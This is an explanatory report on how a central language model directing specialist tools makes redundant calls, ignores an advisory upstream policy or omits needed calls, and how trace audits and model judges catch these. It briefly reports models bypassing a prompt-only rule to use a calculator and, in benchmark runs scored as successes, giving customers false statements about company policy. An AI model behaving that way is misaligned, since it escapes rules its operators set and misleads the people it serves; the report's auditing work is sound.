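# How a central language model fails when it directs specialist tools, and how the failures are checked

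## How a central model directs specialist tools

Many AI systems consist of one large language model and a set of other programs it can use. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. In these systems, it reads a request, chooses which of the other programs to use and in what order, and combines their results into an answer. Engineers often call a model in this position an orchestrator; this report calls it the *central model*. The other programs are *specialists*, each with one narrow job. A specialist can be a calculator, a database query or another AI model. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gave its central model a web search, a program that runs code, several models for mathematics and programming, and general models much larger than the central model.

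A language model produces only text, so it cannot search the web or cancel a booking by itself. Instead, it writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that names a specialist and supplies the inputs, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes tool calls in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The software first gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. The tool named `shell`, for instance, takes a command, a directory to run it in and a time limit. To read the file `README.md`, the model writes a call with the name `shell` and the command `cat README.md`. The software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text the model reads next, under the same identifier as the call.

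### The call loop

After each result, the central model rereads everything, including the new output at the end, and either requests another call or writes its final message. Codex repeats this loop until the model stops requesting calls, which Bolin notes can take hundreds of rounds. Designers therefore usually limit the number of rounds. Su and colleagues stopped their system after at most 50 turns.

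Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, give a compact notation for the loop. Call the task $q$. In the $k$-th call the central model picks a specialist $j_k$ and hands it a selection $E_k$ of the earlier outputs, and the specialist returns a new output $y_k$. After $k$ calls the history is

$$h_k = \big((j_1, E_1, y_1), \ldots, (j_k, E_k, y_k)\big).$$

The central model sees the pair $(q, h_k)$ and has two options: another call $(j, E)$, or *stop*. Each call to specialist $j$ costs $c_j$, and the cap on calls is $K$. Once the model stops, the result earns a reward $R$ between 0 and 1. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

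$$R(q, h) - \lambda \sum_{\text{calls in } h} c_j .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost weighs against success. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey with a very similar formula, lists the number of calls, delay, fees and risk as possible costs. Its notation also makes explicit that a call can change the outside world as well as return information, which matters when the tool cancels bookings or moves money. A run's *trace* is the full record of its inputs, calls, results and messages, in order.

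An invented example from airline customer service shows the parts together. A traveller asks an assistant to cancel a reservation.

1. The central model calls `get_reservation_details`. The output shows an active booking in the traveller's name.
2. It calls `cancel_reservation` with the booking number. The output is a message reporting success.
3. It calls `get_reservation_details` again, with the same inputs as before. The status now reads "cancelled".

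The model then stops and tells the traveller that the booking is gone. The third call repeats the first word for word, but its output confirms that the booking has changed since the first call.

Suppose each call counts as 1, $\lambda$ is 0.05, and a successful cancellation earns a reward of 1. A run with three calls scores $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$. Without the third call, which confirms the cancellation, the run scores 0.90 if the cancellation went through. Suppose also that some cancellations fail silently and earn 0, and that the third call always catches the failure and lets the model repair it. Ignoring any penalty for the repair, the third call raises the average score only if more than 5% of cancellations fail. An airline might well want the confirmation even if only one in a thousand failed. The formula would then not match what the airline wants, and the airline's engineers would have to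 change the reward or add a rule.

### Advisers and binding rules

In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action in some situation and receives a score for the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's internal settings to make high-scoring actions more likely. After many rounds, this produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. This doesn't require showing the program the right action, but the policy is limited by the quality of the score and of the training situations.

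The call loop has this form, so engineers can train the central model itself with reinforcement learning. They can also train a separate, much smaller policy for one recurring choice, such as which version of a specialist to run when a sensor is faulty. Such a policy is called an *upstream policy* if its recommendation reaches the central model before the model chooses. *ENWAR 3.0* (Nazar, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadside wireless controller built this way and names all three of the failures discussed below.

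An upstream policy of this kind is an adviser. It adds a recommendation $r$ to the central model's input, so the model chooses based on $(q, h_k, r)$, but it doesn't change the list of options. Under a binding rule, code removes an option before the model chooses or rejects the call afterwards, and the model cannot bypass it. Only an adviser allows a *departure*, which is any choice that differs from the recommendation. A departure is an *override* if the central model acknowledges it and *ignoring* if it does not.

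Letting the central model depart from the upstream policy can be useful because the model may have information the policy lacks. A policy whose only input is whether each sensor works cannot account for a user's request or an unusual scene. However, the policy was trained on precisely this choice, and the central model may not have been. These considerations do not settle whether the model should depart from the policy in a particular case.

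"Always use the calculator" sounds like a binding rule, but if it appears only in the central model's instructions, nothing prevents the model from doing the sum itself. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) lists bypassing a required calculator among typical failures of such systems. Codex gives the model a message describing the sandbox, a restricted area with limits on files and network access. The sandbox itself confines the shell tool, however the model interprets that message. Bolin adds that tools from outside suppliers run without that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

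### Three arrangements

In the oldest arrangement, a programmer decides in advance which call comes next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, uses the word "workflow" for systems in which language models and tools run along predefined paths in code. A customer service workflow might sort each question into a category, then send refund requests down one route and technical problems down another. Language models may do the work at each step, but they do not choose the steps. This makes a workflow predictable, and Anthropic recommends it for well-defined tasks. It is poorly suited to tasks where the number of steps can't be known beforehand, such as a programming job that turns out to require changes to a dozen files.

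A *prompted central model* chooses which tools to use as it works. Designers describe the tools and rules to a general-purpose language model in its instructions (the prompt) and leave its weights (internal settings) unchanged. In May 2022, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) proposed joining a language model to separate modules for knowledge and reasoning. That October, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a model that alternated between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, and finish. It learned the pattern from six worked examples in its prompt. Even in this small setting, Yao and colleagues found that the model frequently got stuck in a loop, repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

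*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) then used ChatGPT to direct the many specialist models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. ChatGPT split a request into tasks, picked a model for each, and wrote up the results once the models had run. For each model it picked, it also had to fill in a field called "reason". This is an early example of a *justification*, the reason a central model states for a call, a departure or an omission. The field came after the chosen model in the template, so ChatGPT wrote its reason after it had committed to a choice.

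Codex and ENWAR 3.0 are current systems with a prompted central model. Although such models are called "prompted", developers now train general-purpose models to use tools before anyone writes a prompt for them. The remaining arrangement differs in that its central model is trained specifically to direct specialists.

A *central model trained for the role* has had its weights adjusted, usually by reinforcement learning, on runs in which it directed specialists. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Puppeteer, a 2025 system from Tsinghua University and the OpenBMB group, as the earliest clear case among those it covers. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a later model that learns to divide up a task and write instructions for larger models. The training in *E³-Orch*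 (2026) rewards good results, low cost and plans that the system can execute. Puppeteer and E³-Orch both keep the specialists frozen while the central model learns, so the training cannot make a weak specialist strong.

Su and colleagues trained a central model mainly because existing models made lopsided choices when they were only prompted to direct others. GPT-5 sent a disproportionate share of the work to GPT-5-mini, its smaller relative, while the small model Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, the strongest tool available, largely regardless of cost. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, against 35.1% for GPT-5, and at lower cost. Because GPT-5 was among the tools it could call, the result is evidence that a small model can learn to direct stronger ones well, but little evidence of how much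 the small model knows.

### Three failures behind a correct answer

A central model can go wrong in its choice of calls in three ways.

- **Redundant call:** the model makes a call that it could drop or merge into another without losing information, evidence or an effect that the task needs.
- **Ignoring the upstream policy:** the model chooses differently from the recommendation and does not acknowledge it.
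- **Unjustified omission:** the model leaves out a call that the task needs, and the trace supports no reason for leaving it out.

In the airline example, reading the booking a third time right after the confirmation would be redundant. Skipping the confirmation would be an omission, and whether it was unjustified would depend on the airline's requirements and what the trace shows.

All three can occur in a run that ends with a correct answer, because they often don't change the answer. An extra call mostly just adds cost. A model that ignores good advice may still pick something that works, and a single success can't show whether the advice would have worked better. A missing check matters only when there was an error to catch. The reward $R(q, h)$ could in principle depend on the whole history, but many tests score only the final result.

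*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examines redundant calls by comparing an AI system that could use tools on images and text with a reference that could not. The reference correctly answered most of the questions on which the first system had called a tool. Some of those calls may still have been worth making as confirmation, but a count of right answers cannot distinguish the useful confirmations from the unnecessary calls.

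Finding such failures requires a check of the path the model took. A *run-time check* does this while the system is running, before a call takes effect or just after. A *trace audit* examines a finished run, and the auditor may be a person, a set of rules or a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's trace. Sharma and colleagues built an auditing tool, AgentPex, out of model judges and tried it on τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks. In one task, a customer with seven reservations wanted the duplicates cancelled. The central model cancelled the correct two, and the benchmark gave it a full score of 1.0. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, partly because the model never looked at the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. That criticism is debatable, because the confirming step came from a plan that a language model in AgentPex had generated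 for the task, and it may not have been the airline's own rule.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same type, and had GPT-5 judge the traces. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation of procedure. Cao and colleagues also read 131 of the cases themselves and found that some of the problems came from the benchmark, including contradictory scoring and accidental successes. The violations include false statements to customers about company policy as well as wrong or missing actions. The range therefore shows how much a score for the end result can miss, but it doesn't give separate rates for redundant calls, ignored advice or omissions.

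## A roadside wireless system that names all three failures

ENWAR 3.0, a design that Nazar and colleagues published in May 2026, manages the radio link between a moving car and a roadside base station. The link uses millimetre waves, which carry a lot of data but travel in narrow beams that a passing truck can block. The controller has to keep choosing a beam, predict blockages, and decide when to move the connection to a second base station nearby (a handover).

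Before deployment, people score the central model's choice of calls as well as its answers. They want it to call each appropriate specialist exactly once, keep its reasons consistent with the upstream policy, and justify what it leaves out. The three corresponding failures are redundant calls, ignoring the policy, and unjustified omissions.

The last correspondence is loose, because the omission Nazar and colleagues describe concerns a sensor. If the radar is degraded and the policy excludes it, the central model must justify doing without radar. It still calls the specialists that predict beams and blockages, but uses versions that don't rely on radar data. The central model also decides whether it needs any specialist at all, so it could omit a call entirely, but that doesn't happen in the published example.

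### From the sensors to the calls

The roadside station has a camera, a radar and a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with laser light. The car supplies its GPS position. New readings arrive every 300 milliseconds, and the predictions use the latest five, or 1.5 seconds of data.

1. A classifier checks the sensors and sets four yes-or-no flags, one per sensor. It flags a sensor as degraded if more than 30% of its signal is impaired over five consecutive readings.
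2. The upstream policy reads the flags and recommends which sensors to use for predicting beams and which for predicting blockages.
3. A memory supplies history, including earlier choices, each sensor's recent reliability and the length of any current blockage.
4. The central model reads all of this and sends its tool calls to a program called the agent manager, which runs the specialists. In most of the tests the central model was Llama 3.2, a small language model with 3 billion parameters.
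5. The specialists' results go back to the central model, which can make further calls before it writes its report.

The system has four specialists. The beam predictor ranks 64 preset beams, and the blockage predictor estimates the probability that something will block the link within the next 1.5 seconds. A perception specialist describes the vehicles and people nearby. The handover specialist compares the two base stations. It proposes a switch if, for five readings in a row, either the second station is stronger by a set margin, or the first link is blocked and the second station is at least somewhat stronger.

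The parts around the central model did well in tests. The classifier's F1 scores were between 97.8% and 99.9%, depending on the sensor. An F1 score is high only if a system both catches most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. However, Nazar and colleagues created the faults artificially by blurring or darkening camera frames, thinning out the LiDAR points, and adding noise to the radar and GPS data, so real fog or GPS jamming might be harder to detect. In 500 possible handovers, waiting for five readings cut premature switches to 3.5%, from 41.0% for a system that switched at once. The wait is a fixed rule, so this improvement is not evidence about the central model's judgement.

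It isn't entirely clear how much freedom the central model has. In one passage, the agent manager picks the version of each predictor, based on the task and the sensor flags. Elsewhere, the central model picks the version after reading the policy's recommendation. The policy is most likely an adviser, because the people who score the model penalise violations of the policy, which would be pointless if the model had no choice.

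### The policy and its reward

Four sensors allow 15 combinations, from a single sensor to all four. Nazar and colleagues trained a separate version of each predictor for every combination, which gives the policy 15 × 15 = 225 pairs to choose from. They trained the policy with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. They simulated sensor faults in 30% of the training samples.

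In shorter notation, the reward that Nazar and colleagues print for a pair is

$$R = 0.9\,(p_1 + p_2) - 0.1\,(t_1 - t_2).$$

Here $p_1$ is the accuracy of the beam predictor and $p_2$ is the F1 score of the blockage predictor, both adjusted for any reliance on degraded sensors. The terms $t_1$ and $t_2$ are their running times, scaled to be comparable. The accompanying text describes both times as penalties, so the sign between them should be a plus. With the printed minus sign, a slower blockage predictor increases the reward.

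The sign can change the recommendation, for example if the radar is degraded and running times are divided by 67 milliseconds, roughly the longest in the tests. For blockages, the camera alone has an F1 score of 98.1% and takes 22 milliseconds, while the camera with LiDAR has 96.2% and takes 37. The printed formula gives the camera alone 0.916 and the slower, less accurate pair 0.922. If both times count as penalties, the camera alone scores higher, at 0.850 to 0.810. The policy recommends the camera alone in the published example of this situation. This suggests that the minus sign is a misprint, though one recommendation isn't enough to establish which formula the code used.

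Nazar and colleagues then used 1,000 simulated episodes to compare the policy with random selection and with a rule. Half of the episodes had no sensor faults.

| Selection method | Average reward | Optimal choices | Selections using degraded sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 13.2% | 61.5% |
| Rule-based | 1.04 | 67.1% | 38.7% |
| PPO policy | 1.25 | 86.6% | 12.9% |

The policy does better than the other two methods on every measure, but their figures don't fit the description of the test. If half the episodes had no degraded sensors, at most 50% of all selections could have used one, yet the figure for random selection is 61.5%. The percentages may cover only the episodes with faults, in which case the policy's 12.9% would be about 6% of all episodes. Random selection should also pick the single best of 225 pairs only 0.4% of the time. The reported rate of 13.2% would make sense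 if about 30 pairs counted as optimal in a typical episode.

The rule is the more important comparison, because an engineer who doubted a trained policy would write a rule instead. According to the main text, the rule picks the most accurate version that uses only healthy sensors. Such a rule should almost never use a degraded sensor, but this one did in 38.7% of its selections. An appendix describes it instead as a fixed list of combinations in order of priority. The test therefore doesn't show that the trained policy beats a rule that actually excludes the flagged sensors.

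There is also reason to think a rule would be enough. Nazar and colleagues mention features from the memory as an input, but they define the policy's observation as the four flags alone, which have only 16 possible combinations. The reward is the sum of one part for beams and one for blockages, so an engineer could find the best version of each predictor separately. The engineer would compare 30 numbers for each combination of flags and store the best versions in a table.

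The policy recommended the best pair in 86.6% of these episodes, so even a central model that always followed it would have missed the best pair in the other 13.4%. The test did not measure how often the central model followed the policy's recommendations.

### Priming the central model

*Priming* is the name Nazar and colleagues give to their preparation of the central model. They show it a scene, including the state of the sensors, the memory and the policy's recommendation. The model responds with its calls and its reasons, and a person scores the response from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

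- **Correctness:** whether the decisions about beam, blockage and handover are valid.
- **Agentic justification:** whether the policy's recommendation and the condition of the sensors fit together.
- **Clarity:** whether the explanation is well structured, complete and free of repetition.

If the score is 8.5 or lower, the person gives feedback and revises the prompt, for instance by adding a worked example, and the model tries again. Each session allowed up to 20 rounds, and over ten sessions the model needed four on average to pass. Nazar and colleagues don't explain how the three criteria combine into one score, and they don't report how many people did the scoring or how closely they agreed.

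The method is inspired by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which uses people's ratings to change a model's weights, but priming changes only the text the model reads. Nazar and colleagues write that the primed model in the deployed system has internalised the reasoning patterns and no longer relies on the priming template. This claim is hard to interpret because, with unchanged weights, the lessons must still be somewhere in the model's input, perhaps in saved examples or in the record of the priming session. The efficiency measures for the whole system include LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, but Nazar and colleagues don't connect it to priming.

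The mathematical description of priming doesn't match the procedure either. It consists of the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R_\theta(s, a)\big],$$

where $s$ is the scene, $a$ the response, $\pi$ the model's behaviour and $R_\theta$ the score. An update of this kind normally adjusts a model so that it earns higher scores. Here, though, $\theta$ stands for the settings of the scoring rubric. Taken literally, the formula raises the average score by making the scoring more lenient, while the model goes on behaving as before. The text describes the rubric as fixed, so this can't be what happened.

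Algorithm 1, the step-by-step version, is closer to the text because it revises the prompt after a low score, but its stopping condition is reversed. The loop runs "until" the score is at or below the threshold and the number of rounds is within the limit. A first response that scores 2.4 meets both conditions and would end priming, and one that scores 9.1 would continue it. Replacing "until" with "while" gives the procedure the text describes.

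Nazar and colleagues write that priming "enforces" calls that are consistent with the policy and not redundant. "Enforces" is too strong a word for a method that works through the prompt. They describe no code that would reject a second call to the same specialist, so the central model can still make one.

### One scene in three rounds

The published example is a junction with a stop sign and three vehicles. The radar is 42.1% degraded, over the 30% limit, while the other sensors average 25.9%. The policy recommends the camera, GPS and LiDAR for predicting the beam, and the camera alone for predicting blockages. With these inputs, the beam predictor has the right beam among its top three 88.5% of the time, and the blockage predictor has an F1 score of 98.1%. Both are the most accurate versions that don't use radar, so a simple rule that picked versions on that basis would have made the same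 recommendation.

A blockage has lasted more than 1.5 seconds, and the second base station offers a stronger beam, so the conditions for a handover are met. The central model responds three times.

1. The first prompt asks for a beam, the blockage status and a decision on the handover. It also warns the model that repeated calls will cost it points. The model calls the blockage and handover specialists twice each, and the beam and perception specialists once. The response scores 2.4.
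2. The reviewer asks for a justification of the handover and more detail about the objects nearby, and tells the model not to call any specialist more than once. This time it calls each specialist once. It also gives the positions of the objects and compares the power of the two stations. The response scores 7.3.
3. The reviewer supplies a template with eight headings, such as the state of the environment, the policy's selection and the handover status. The model fills in all eight and recommends the handover. This response scores 9.1, and the reviewer tells the model to keep to that quality.

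The model made repeated calls despite the warning about penalties and stopped after a direct instruction. That is some evidence that a direct instruction works better than a warning, but it comes from a single scene. The scores also don't isolate the reviewer's penalty for repeated calls, because the second response improved in other ways too. The example omits the inputs and results of the repeated calls, so it is unclear whether the second call to the blockage specialist returned anything new.

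Repeated calls are the only one of the three failures that the example may contain. Reviewers would penalise disregarding the policy, but the example doesn't show this, because the central model agrees with the policy throughout and lists that agreement among its reasons in the first response. Leaving out the radar is justified, since the model cites the 42.1% degradation, which is over the limit.

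The response that scored 9.1 also contains a faulty reason. The central model writes that the second station's beam fits the power and direction requirements better than the first station's beam. The second station's beam does have more power, 0.149 against 0.123, but its angle is further from the car's bearing of 52.92°. It points to 50.86°, which is 2.06° away, while the first station's beam points to 51.89°, which is 1.03° away. The bearing is also measured from the first station, so it can't show how well a beam from the second station fits. The greater power still supports the handover, but the reviewer either missed the error or did not consider it serious.

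### What the correctness score measures

Nazar and colleagues tested the system on 50 questions for each of the 15 sensor combinations, or 750 in total, and wrote a reference answer for every question. They call their measure *reasoning correctness*. Items such as the number of the beam or the handover status must match the reference answer exactly, while explanations earn credit for having a similar meaning. For the details, they refer to the first version of the system, where Nazar, Celik and colleagues (2024), in *ENWAR*, defined correctness as

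$$\text{Correctness} = \omega \cos(E_a, E_t) + (1 - \omega)\, F_1 .$$

$E_a$ and $E_t$ are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the answer and the reference, and their cosine is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. $F_1$ measures how well the facts in the two texts agree. The weight $\omega$ is 0.25 by default, so factual agreement counts three times as much as similarity in meaning. The measure comes from Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating language model systems, where *answer correctness* is also a weighted average of factual and semantic similarity.

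An answer with a cosine of 0.90 and an $F_1$ of 0.86 scores $0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.86 = 0.87$. The score is the same whether the central model made four calls or six, because the formula has no term for calls. An omitted call lowers the score only if it makes the answer worse. A departure from the policy can lower the score if the reference answer names the recommended sensors, but then the departure looks like any other factual error.

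Nazar and colleagues ran an *ablation*, a series of tests with different components switched on, to find out how much each one contributes. The baseline was the same language model with a fixed prompt. One component was *chain-of-thought* prompting, which means instructing the model to reason step by step. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model with all four sensors.

| Components added to the baseline | Reasoning correctness |
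|---|---|
| None | 69.4% |
| Policy | 78.3% |
| Memory | 81.9% |
| Chain of thought | 82.2% |
| Priming | 82.5% |
| Chain of thought, memory and policy | 84.9% |
| Priming, memory and policy | 86.0% |
| Full system | 87.3% |

The full system scores 17.9 percentage points above the baseline, but priming, the step in which people penalise bad calls, accounts for little of that gain. On its own, priming is only 0.3 points better than chain-of-thought prompting, which requires no human scoring. With the memory and the policy in place, its advantage is 1.1 points. Each sensor combination has only 50 questions, so one question is worth 2 points, and Nazar and colleagues give no margins of error. They too attribute most of the gain to structured reasoning, and credit priming mainly with better alignment and consistency.

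Priming might also raise the score by teaching the model a format. The reviewer's template in the example has headings for the blockage status, the handover and the predicted beam, all of which the test questions cover. A model that has learned to fill in those headings will leave out fewer of the expected facts, even if it is no better at choosing calls.

A system can score high on this kind of test without a policy or priming. *ENWAR 2.0*, by Nazar, Celik and colleagues, evaluated a predecessor that had neither, also with 750 questions. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the predecessor reached 89.7% correctness in explaining its choice of beams. ENWAR 3.0 reached 89.3% with a model of that size, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer questions also cover blockages and handovers.

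Nazar and colleagues give no rates for repeated calls, departures from the policy or omissions, before or after priming, so it is unknown whether priming made any of the three failures less common. They list the system's final action in 13 situations, such as heavy fog or GPS jamming, but they don't include counts of calls or compare the actions with the policy's recommendations. One of the actions relies on a LiDAR scanner that the same row lists as broken. The missing failure rates matter because the slowest cycle already takes 289.7 of the available 300 milliseconds, which leaves little time for an extra call.

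These rates could have been measured on the 750 test questions. The central model's calls are structured requests, so a short program could count the runs with two calls to the same specialist and compare the chosen sensors with the recommended ones. If none of the 750 runs had contained a repeated call, the true rate would very likely be below about 0.4%, assuming the runs were independent. Repeating the count with the unprimed model would then show the effect of priming. Omissions are harder to count, because someone must first decide which calls each question needs.

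Other researchers in telecommunications have begun to score tool calls. *TelcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system recognises the user's intent, calls the right tools and reaches the right resolution. *CTBench* (2026), a set of troubleshooting tasks, measures whether the final answer is correct and how many of the diagnostic steps marked by experts the system carries out. The second measure reveals omitted steps even when the final answer is correct, but it misses redundant calls because extra steps don't change how many of the experts' steps were completed.

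## When a repeated call is redundant

"Repeated" describes how a call looks in the trace, and "redundant" describes what it contributes. A redundant call, as defined earlier, is one that the central model could remove or merge into another without loss. To make this exact, let $N$ be the information, evidence and effects that the task needs, and $G(h)$ the set of things that the calls in history $h$ supply. Call $k$ is removable if

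$$N \cap G(h \setminus k) = N \cap G(h),$$

where $h \setminus k$ is the same history without that call. Two calls are mergeable if one call could replace both and still supply everything in $N$.

The list includes evidence because a call can be useful without reporting a new fact. In the airline example, the call that confirmed the cancellation reported nothing new, but if the airline requires that confirmation, it belongs to $N$ and the call is not redundant.

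If a model makes the same lookup twice, an auditor can remove either call without losing information, but not both. The auditor therefore has to remove calls one at a time, and would normally keep the earlier lookup and count the later one as redundant.

A finished trace also contains calls that are removable in hindsight but that the model could not have avoided. For example, the model often has to run a search to learn that it finds nothing useful. Such a search is the central model's fault only if the model already had good reason to expect it to find nothing useful.

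### Repeats that serve a purpose

A *retry* repeats a call that failed and so returned no result. It makes sense if the cause of the failure may have passed, as with a busy server. If the model misspelt a file name, repeating the call unchanged is redundant because it will fail again. Retrying an action such as a payment risks doing it twice, because the first call may have taken effect even if its reply never arrived.

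*Polling* means querying a source again because its answer may have changed. A programming assistant might check every minute whether a long test has finished. The reply "still running" is useful because it means the model should keep waiting. If the assistant checked every second during a ten-minute test, most of the checks would be redundant.

A *second measurement* repeats a call to catch errors. Suppose a specialist is wrong 10% of the time. If its errors on two attempts are independent, both attempts are wrong 1% of the time, and the model can detect an error when the two results disagree. An ordinary program makes the same error whenever it receives the same input, so repeating that call is redundant.

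A call that was *never needed*, such as using a calculator for 2 + 2, also meets the definition, even though it repeats nothing. An auditor can find a redundant repeat by comparing it with earlier calls, but recognising an unneeded call requires knowing what the task requires and what the model could do alone. The remedy for repeats is better use of earlier results, while the remedy for unneeded calls is a more accurate estimate of what the model already knows.

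### Three hard cases

A repeated sensor query is redundant if the central model sends it before a new reading arrives, because it would return the same data. In ENWAR 3.0, a query repeated after 300 milliseconds would return a new reading, and a car at 50 km/h would have moved about four metres in that time. The handover rule also requires five readings in a row, so some repetition is part of the design.

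Whether a repeated call is redundant also depends on how quickly the requested information changes. Nazar and colleagues included a separate program that describes the weather, the light and the type of street from a camera frame, for instance once an hour. These change slowly, so running it again after 300 milliseconds would be wasteful. A repeat is worthwhile if the information may have changed enough to affect the decision.

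Software that looks for identical text will miss a query that the model repeats in other words. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of redundant calls, uses a looser test based on *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. A call counts as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, the inputs have a similarity of at least 0.8, and the result has a similarity of at least 0.9 to an earlier result.

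In an invented example, the queries "Population of Peru 2010" and "how many people lived in Peru in 2010" share two of nine different words. Their similarity is 0.22, so the test misses the duplicate. Two ten-word queries that differ only in the year share nine of eleven different words. Their similarity of 0.82 passes the threshold for inputs, so only comparing their results can tell them apart.

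The wording of a query is a poor guide to whether it is redundant, because the effect of rewording depends on the tool. A second database request with the same meaning as the first is redundant. A search engine may return different pages for a reworded query, and one of them may contain the missing fact. If the specialist is itself a language model, a reworded question can help check the first answer, though both answers may share the same mistake.

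The last case is a re-read after the first result has left the model's context, the text it can currently use. Anthropic's research system had a limit of 200,000 tokens (pieces of words), after which the software cut the text. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes at length from the company's June 2025 account, in which the central model saved its plan to a separate memory because of this limit. If a result is gone from both the context and any such memory, a second read is not redundant, because the model has no other way to recover the information. The repeated call is still wasteful, but the software caused the waste by discarding the result. A second read is redundant if the result is still in the context and the model overlooks it.

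An auditor can't distinguish these situations from a list of calls alone, so the trace must also record the text in the model's context at each step.

### Removable calls in 221 runs

Ye and colleagues looked for removable calls in 221 runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many steps and several tools to answer. The runs came from the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3.5. A model judge, Qwen3.8-27B, examined each call in turn and marked those that Qwen3.5 could have deleted or merged into a neighbouring call.

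At least one call was removable in 183 runs (82.8%). The share was 85.7% for the smaller model and 80.2% for the larger. The 183 runs averaged 5.7 removable calls each, and 68.0% of all calls were removable.

"All calls" means the calls in all 221 runs, not only in the 183 with waste. The main text is unclear on this, but in Appendix A Ye and colleagues refer to the 68.0% "on the 221 separately collected trajectories". The figures then imply about 1,530 calls in total, or 6.9 per run. The same two models averaged more calls per run in a later test (8.3 and 10.7), but those runs were collected separately.

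The reliability of these numbers depends on the judge. In a later round it labelled 7,964 calls, and it marked as removable 99.8% of the 1,307 that the near-duplicate test flagged. This is reassuring about plain repeats, but they make up only 16% of the calls. The harder labels, such as whether a search was irrelevant, have no comparable check, and Ye and colleagues report no comparison with human reviewers. The judge also had the correct answer and the whole run in that round, so it could identify dead ends that the model could not have foreseen.

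Runs that succeed with fewer calls are better evidence that many of the calls were unnecessary. Ye and colleagues trained a version of the 9-billion-parameter model to make fewer calls. On the 37 questions that both the original and the trained version answered correctly in every run, the trained version made 57.5% fewer calls.

For example, on one question the original 27-billion-parameter model found the right trial in its first search and opened the page with its second call, but then made 13 more calls. Seven of them repeated searches for the same trial identifier, and three were Python programs written to find the right field in the same data. A trained version of the model reached the same answer in three calls.

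### Why the commonest waste does the least harm

Ye and colleagues sort the waste into three forms. *Calls with no increment* return nothing new that is relevant to the task. They include irrelevant searches, further checks of a fact the model has already confirmed, and several small requests where one would do. *Repeated calls* closely match an earlier call in tool, inputs and result. An *evidence gap* occurs when the model doesn't follow up a useful clue in a result.

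All three occurred in a 20-call run of the smaller model. A link to a World Bank table with the relevant figures appeared in the results of six different calls, but the model never opened it. Only five of the 20 calls advanced the task, and the model reached the limit on calls without giving an answer.

| Form of waste | Runs affected, out of 183 | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with no increment | 166 (90.7%) | 42.2% |
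| Repeated calls | 116 (63.4%) | 68.1% |
| Evidence gaps | 76 (41.5%) | 73.7% |

One run can contain several forms, so the percentages in the middle column add up to more than 100%. The most common form has the lowest error rate, partly because of how the forms are defined. A model that rechecks a confirmed fact already has that fact, so the extra call takes time but doesn't harm the answer, whereas a model with an evidence gap lacks something it needs. Repeated calls often mean that the model is stuck, and they can use up the limit before it answers. In the later test, 15.6% of the smaller model's runs reached the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer.

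The counts also allow a sharper comparison, between runs with and without repeated calls, that Ye and colleagues do not make. Of the 116 runs with repeated calls, 79 (68.1%) gave wrong answers. Of the 166 runs that had calls with no increment, 70 gave wrong answers. The other 17 runs can add at most 17 more, for a maximum of 87 across all 183 runs. So at most 8 of the 67 runs without repeated calls (12%) gave wrong answers.

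This is a large difference, but it doesn't prove that repetition causes wrong answers. A hard question can leave a model with no good next step, which may lead it both to repeat itself and to fail. Repetition is a useful warning sign either way. A simple count of calls is less useful, because a harmless extra check adds as much to the count as the fifth attempt at a failing search.

### Repeated reading in a simulated company

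*MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated tool calls in office work. It used 47 simulated situations at software companies, with messages in Slack, tickets in the project tracker Linear, and code in a Git repository. In each situation, the model had to answer several questions without knowing the later ones beforehand. An efficient model would reuse what it had read for the earlier questions.

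Deshpande and colleagues define a redundant call as one that is equivalent to an earlier call or *subsumed* by it, meaning the earlier call already covered the request. Their example is a request for one ticket after a request for all tickets. A model judge compared the calls and classified 20.6% of GPT-5's and 23.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as redundant. These figures are much lower than 68.0% partly because the definition excludes calls that were never needed. Whether one call subsumes another depends on what the tool returns. If the list of all tickets contains only titles, opening a ticket supplies new information.

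They describe three patterns of repeated access:

- The model makes a general request, such as `list_tickets()`, and then a more specific version of it, such as `list_tickets(limit=100)`.
- After a gap of three or more turns, the model reads the same thing again. In one run GPT-5 requested the unread messages in its 11th and 23rd calls, and in another it opened the same ticket in its 8th and 25th.
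- The model widens its view step by step, for instance by reading 50 messages from a channel and then 100.

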